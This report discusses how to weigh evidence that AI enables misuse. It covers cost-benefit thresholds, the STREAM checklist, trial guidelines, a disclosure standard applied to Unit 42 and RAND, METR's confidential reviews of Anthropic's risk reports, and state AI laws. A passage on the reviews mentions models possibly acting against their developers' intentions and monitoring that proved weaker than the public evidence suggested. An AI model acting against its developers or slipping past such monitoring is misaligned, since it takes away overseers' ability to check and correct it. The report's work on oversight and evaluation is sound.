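This is an argument about when to act, and it does not make the vendor's claim any more probable. A simple rule keeps the two questions apart. If a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L* should the threat prove real, it is worth taking when

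*p* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that the threat is real. The break-even probability is therefore *C*/*L*.

If a company can prevent a $2 million loss by spending $100,000, the precaution is worth buying when the threat has more than a 5% chance of being real. A manager who already put that chance at 20% should have bought it, and a vendor's report that raises the estimate to 27% doesn't change the decision. If the precaution costs $500,000, the break-even probability is 25%, and the same report justifies buying it. Weak evidence can therefore decide a close call, but for many precautions the estimate is too far from the break-even probability for such evidence to matter.

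When the possible loss is very large, a low probability can justify a lot of caution. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 even though the uplift it measured was below its own threshold. The company only had to judge that wrongly treating the model as safe would be far worse than the burden of the safeguards, not that the model was probably dangerous.

Taken too far, this reasoning would justify spending any amount on any threat, as long as a vendor could describe a bad enough disaster. Precautions compete for the same money and staff, so organisations still need realistic probabilities to decide which to take first. A hospital that buys an expensive product to stop autonomous AI attacks may have less to spend on replacing unpatched devices, which human attackers already exploit.

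Weaker evidence strengthens the case for precautions that are cheap, easy to reverse and useful even if the vendor is wrong. Requiring a second login step and removing unnecessary permissions would make many attacks harder, whether or not the attackers use AI. A long contract for a product that protects only against AI agents is riskier, so the buyer should want better evidence than a simulation by the company selling it.

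It is better for officials and security managers to say "we think this is unlikely, but we are preparing for it anyway" than to exaggerate the probability to win support for a sensible precaution. Other people will use the same figure for different decisions, such as setting insurance prices or restricting access to a model, where overstating the risk does harm.

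## Standards for credible evidence of misuse risk

Many of the discounts in the worked example stand in for facts that the vendor could have published. Readers would have to guess much less if they knew how many times the vendor ran the attack and how long a human team took on the same network. Researchers have written standards for tests of what a model knows about chemistry and biology, and for randomised trials with people, but neither set of standards covers a security company's staged attack.

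### STREAM and what model reports leave out

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, from August 2025, is a checklist for the reports that developers publish with new models. It has 28 criteria in six categories and covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks for scoring a model.

| Category | Examples of what the developer should report |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The type of attacker and weapon; the scores that would show the model has or lacks a dangerous ability; a sample question |
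| Construction and grading | The number of questions; who wrote the answer key; how often graders agreed |
| Elicitation (how testers got the model to do its best) | The version tested; which safeguards were on |
| Model performance | The average score, its margin of error and the number of runs |
| Baseline performance | Who took the same test, how they scored and how long they had, or why there is no human comparison |
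| Interpretation | What result would have changed the conclusion; how long staff had to consider the results before release; any disagreements |

The standard covers only how developers report their tests. A developer can meet every criterion with a badly flawed test, but readers will be able to see the flaws.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checked three model reports from spring 2025 against the standard. Some criteria are alternatives, depending on who graded the test and whether people also took it, so at most 23 apply to any one test. For 16 of the 23, at least one report gave some or all of the required information, but each report on its own met fewer. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 fully or partly met at most 11 criteria for any one test, and Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of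 19. OpenAI's report on its o3 model met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another.

No report met the remaining seven criteria. None included a sample question, a full account of how the testers elicited the model's best performance, or a description of what results would have proved its conclusions wrong.

A test's answer format can affect whether one model appears better than another. For example, OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran a harder version in which the model has to find all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report could have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology. This was not concealment, because OpenAI had stated which format it used and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended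 method.

Reed and colleagues also helped write the standard, so their audit is not an independent test of whether its requirements are the right ones. They chose three of the most detailed reports of the time, which suggests that most others were worse. All three reports came out before the standard did, so the audit can't show whether the standard has had any effect.

Benchmarks are also only part of the evidence. Epoch AI found that they made up about 80% of Google DeepMind's tests for biological risk, 50% of OpenAI's and 40% of Anthropic's. The first version of STREAM therefore leaves out most of Anthropic's tests, including its trials with people.

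### Rules for trials with people

An appendix to STREAM gives provisional advice on uplift studies, based on interviews with people who had run them. Researchers should explain:

- how they chose the task and whether specialists helped. Many interviewees thought a written attack plan was a highly dubious stand-in for a real attack, which is a criticism of the method Amazon and Anthropic used.
- how they defined groups such as "novices", how they recruited them and how large an effect the study could detect.
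- what they did to keep the control group away from AI. Bonuses for good results make people try harder, but also give them a reason to cheat.
- what AI training participants received, which models they used and whether safeguards were on. Training only the AI group could accidentally teach that group some biology.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets out five principles and turns them into 33 guidelines. Three of the principles are internal, construct and external validity. The other two are that the statistics must support the conclusion, and that other people must be able to see what the researchers did, repeat it and verify it.

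Under the guideline on advance registration, researchers should post their full protocol and analysis plan in a public registry before the trial. Afterwards, they should report every departure from the plan and say which analyses they added later. Otherwise, a team that measures 12 outcomes could present the one with the best result as the one it had planned to test.

The guideline on compliance deals with control groups that use AI anyway. Researchers should track AI use with activity logs or screen recordings instead of relying on what participants admit. The main analysis should compare everyone according to the group they were assigned to, whatever they actually did. A second analysis can then estimate the effect of using AI on people who followed their assignment:

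effect of use = difference between groups / (share of AI group using AI − share of control group using AI)

Suppose 26% of the AI group and 20% of the control group succeeded, and 90% of the AI group and 30% of the control group used AI. The success rates differ by 6 percentage points. Dividing this by the difference in AI use, 0.6, gives an estimated effect of use of 10 points. This assumes that being assigned to the AI group changed people's results only by changing whether they used AI.

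The paper treats fixed model versions as part of internal validity and has no separate guideline on them. If a company silently updates its model halfway through a trial, the result is an average over two different products. Researchers can avoid this by fixing the version at the start.

The guidelines also set a stricter p-value threshold for new claims about AI's effects, 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. This would make trials considerably more expensive. Detecting a doubling from 6.6% would take about 540 people in each group instead of 320, by the formula used earlier for Active Site's laboratory trial. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms, but in a trial of the same size it also makes real uplift easier to miss, which could be the worse mistake when the harm is severe.

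Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves a study, as the paper acknowledges. Most of them adapt long-standing practice in medicine and the social sciences, so they are a reasonable guide to designing a trial, but there is less reason to reject a study just because it misses a few.

RAND's recommendations are meant to make separate studies easier to combine. After their hacking trial, Aguirre and colleagues called for standard measures of uplift in cyberattacks, focused on the steps where a little help could quickly lead to more successful attacks. They also want regulators to require developers to report uplift, and AI companies and threat investigators to build a widely accessible database linking AI misuse to malicious activity.

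Such a database could link an account that Anthropic banned to an intrusion that a responder investigated, which neither Anthropic nor the responder can do alone. It could also show when two companies were describing the same attack. Like other incident data, it would lack a baseline.

### Nine things to disclose

A standard for published misuse claims, including those from vendors, can be much shorter than 33 guidelines. The nine items below would give readers most of what they need to decide how much to discount a claim.

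| Item | What to publish | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity claimed | The measure, with separate results with and without AI | A ratio alone hides the size of the difference |
| Baseline | A result without AI on the same task | Without one, there is no uplift to report |
| Human parameters | The source of every figure for human time, success or susceptibility | A guess can look like a measurement |
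| Runs and failures | All attempts, with the typical result as well as the best | A single success may be the best of many attempts |
| Defences | The security tools and people opposing the attack | Results on an undefended target may not hold on a defended one |
| Model and date | The version, its safeguards and tools, and when the test took place | Results can go out of date within months |
| Advance plan | The measure and threshold chosen beforehand, and any later changes | A publisher could otherwise pick the most striking result |
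| Funding and interests | Who paid, who could block publication and what they sell | Readers can judge which way the result may lean |
| Outside check | Who else saw the raw results, and on what terms | Most readers can't check the evidence themselves |

Vendors should be allowed to answer "We didn't do this," just as STREAM lets a developer explain why it has no human baseline. But their answers should limit what they claim. A vendor with no baseline can report that its AI agent stole the data, but not that AI made the theft 100 times faster.

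Adding up the passes would also be misleading, because the items are not interchangeable. For example, full disclosure of funding does not make up for a missing baseline.

### The standard applied to two publications

Palo Alto Networks' May 2025 post on the 25-minute attack and RAND's summary of its hacking trial are short public accounts of longer work. A publication passes an item in the table if a reader can find the answer in it.

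| Item | Unit 42's post | RAND's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity claimed | Partly: clear start and end points, but no stated comparison for "100 times" | Partly: differences in completion rates, but not the rates themselves |
| Baseline | Fail | Pass: a control group attempted the same challenges |
| Human parameters | Fail: doesn't say which human time it used | Pass: measured on participants |
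| Runs and failures | Fail | Partly: 157 participants, but no counts for each skill level |
| Defences | Fail | Fail: not mentioned |
| Model and date | Fail | Pass: names the models and gives the dates |
| Advance plan | Fail | Fail: not mentioned |
| Funding and interests | Pass: the company published its own test under its own name | Pass: names the government body that commissioned it |
| Outside check | Fail | Partly: RAND had the report peer-reviewed, but the summary offers no data |

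RAND's failures are easier to forgive because a full research report has room for details that a summary omits. Still, many readers will see only the summary, which could have given both completion rates in one more sentence.

The post's failures matter more because they undermine its main claim. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests that a sound claim should fit into a sentence that names the people and task, the kind of AI access, the size of the change, the comparison and the period. RAND's result nearly fits, lacking only a margin of error, but the 100-fold claim can't because the post names no comparison.

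If Unit 42 ran the attack once on a laboratory network with no defenders, it could easily have described the result honestly: "In one test on an undefended network, AI copied out the data 25 minutes after break-in. We did not time a human team." This wording would have been less useful as advertising, but it would have given security staff the same warning without implying that the test measured uplift.

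### Hazard, cost and delay

Few of the nine items require details that would help attackers, such as a grading rubric for weapons plans or an unfixed flaw in widely used software. Developers can reasonably object to disclosing such details.

STREAM allows a developer to leave dangerous details out of its report if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes that body's statement. The report can also include a sample question with the dangerous parts blacked out, leaving enough to show how hard it is. Amazon's paper recommends fixing thresholds before a trial. A company that wants to keep its thresholds secret could give them to an outside body that later confirms they didn't change.

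Cost is a weak objection to describing existing tests, since a company already knows how many times it ran an attack and which model it used. It is a stronger objection to running better tests, such as those with a human baseline, but a baseline for a staged cyberattack need not cost anywhere near the $1.9 million of the laboratory trial. Three teams of two people, each given two days on the same network, would take 12 person-days. The result would be imprecise, but far better than a comparison with criminals attacking other networks. Even that may be too much for a small research group, which is another reason to accept "we didn't do this" as an answer.

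A company that sees criminals using a new method should warn people that day, before anyone has designed a trial, because delay can do real harm. It can report what it has seen and publish a figure for uplift later, when it has one. Developers deciding whether to release a model have less excuse for rushing, because they control the date. STREAM asks them to state how long their staff had to consider the results before release, which would at least expose a rushed decision.

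A standard could also encourage vagueness. If companies face nine questions for a precise claim and none for a vague one, some will stop giving details. Readers can counter this by discounting a result more for each missing answer, and by being less certain how large the discount should be, so that a missing answer reduces the result's weight more than an unflattering one would.

### Confidential review

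A company that can't publish its evidence can show it to outside reviewers who publish their conclusions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did such a review for METR in October 2026, titled *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The section they reviewed is about whether Anthropic's models might cause catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions, rather than about misuse. But in both cases, outsiders have to judge a reassuring claim without seeing all the evidence for it.

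Anthropic concluded that the risk was low. The reviewers' best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples missing from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public report could not have discovered this, which is the best argument for confidential review.

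The terms of the review were weak. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could not look for evidence that the company had left out. Anthropic could also have redacted or blocked the review. It did neither, and the reviewers reported only minor changes in response to the company's comments. The criticism in the published review is some evidence that Anthropic did not abuse its veto.

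A company's veto over publication does the most damage when the company can hire several reviewers. As an invented example, suppose a reviewer endorses a true safety claim 90% of the time and a false one 30% of the time. One endorsement then has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the company quietly hires three independent reviewers and blocks any criticism, at least one endorsement will appear 99.9% of the time when the claim is true and about 66% of the time when it is false, so the ratio falls to about 1.5. Companies should therefore announce each review before it begins, so that readers can tell if one is missing.

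Anthropic has since agreed to give reviewers more access. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's, and that it was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. It also said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. SecureBio's expertise would suit a review of biological misuse, although it also designs some of the tests that developers use.

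More access did not mean that the public saw more of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help rival developers. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on the redactions, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other experts can't help choose between them without seeing the evidence.

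Reviewers with this access still disagreed with the company in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Reviews can also lead a company to change its documents. In May, METR (2026) published both an original and an updated review of an earlier risk report, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report to match. Publishing both versions lets readers see what changed after the reviewers and the company talked.

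Under confidential review, readers have to trust the reviewer instead of the company. This is an improvement if the reviewer has less to gain, but readers still can't check the evidence themselves. For a misuse claim, a reviewer could check the group sizes, the control group's results and the graders' scores, then state which of the nine items the company had met. The company should be able to remove dangerous details but not block the conclusion.

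A reviewer also needs a definite claim to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing is premature because companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or disprove. Cotra was writing about humans losing control of AI, which there is no settled way to measure. Misuse uplift is easier to define. A trial could disprove the claim "Our model raises novices' success at this task by less than 5 percentage points over internet search", even if nobody can measure the resulting risk of an attack precisely.

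### What the law requires

Three US states have passed laws on large AI developers that are relevant to this evidence. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (law firm Morrison Foerster, 2026) describe the laws' main requirements.

| Law | In force | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks; incident reports within 15 days; protection for whistleblowers |
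| New York, RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | Published safety frameworks; reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Requirements similar to the other two, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

None of these requirements sets a standard for evidence of uplift. The requirement to publish a framework does not specify a baseline, a minimum number of participants or a way to count failures. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they set and assess their own thresholds for catastrophic risk, but lets them choose the evidence. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. That prohibition could cover an invented result, but probably not an honest trial with three people in the control group.

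The Illinois audits could help, depending on what the auditors examine. If auditors check only whether a company followed its own framework, a company with a lax framework could pass easily. If they also examine whether the tests support the company's conclusions, they will need criteria for judging a test, and the existing standards are an obvious place to start. The incident reports could supply RAND's proposed database, though they will cover only incidents developers notice.

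All three laws apply to companies that develop frontier models. They don't cover a security company that claims other companies' AI made an attack 100 times faster. Pressure to support such claims has to come from customers, insurers and journalists, who can ask what baseline was used before they buy the product or print the number.
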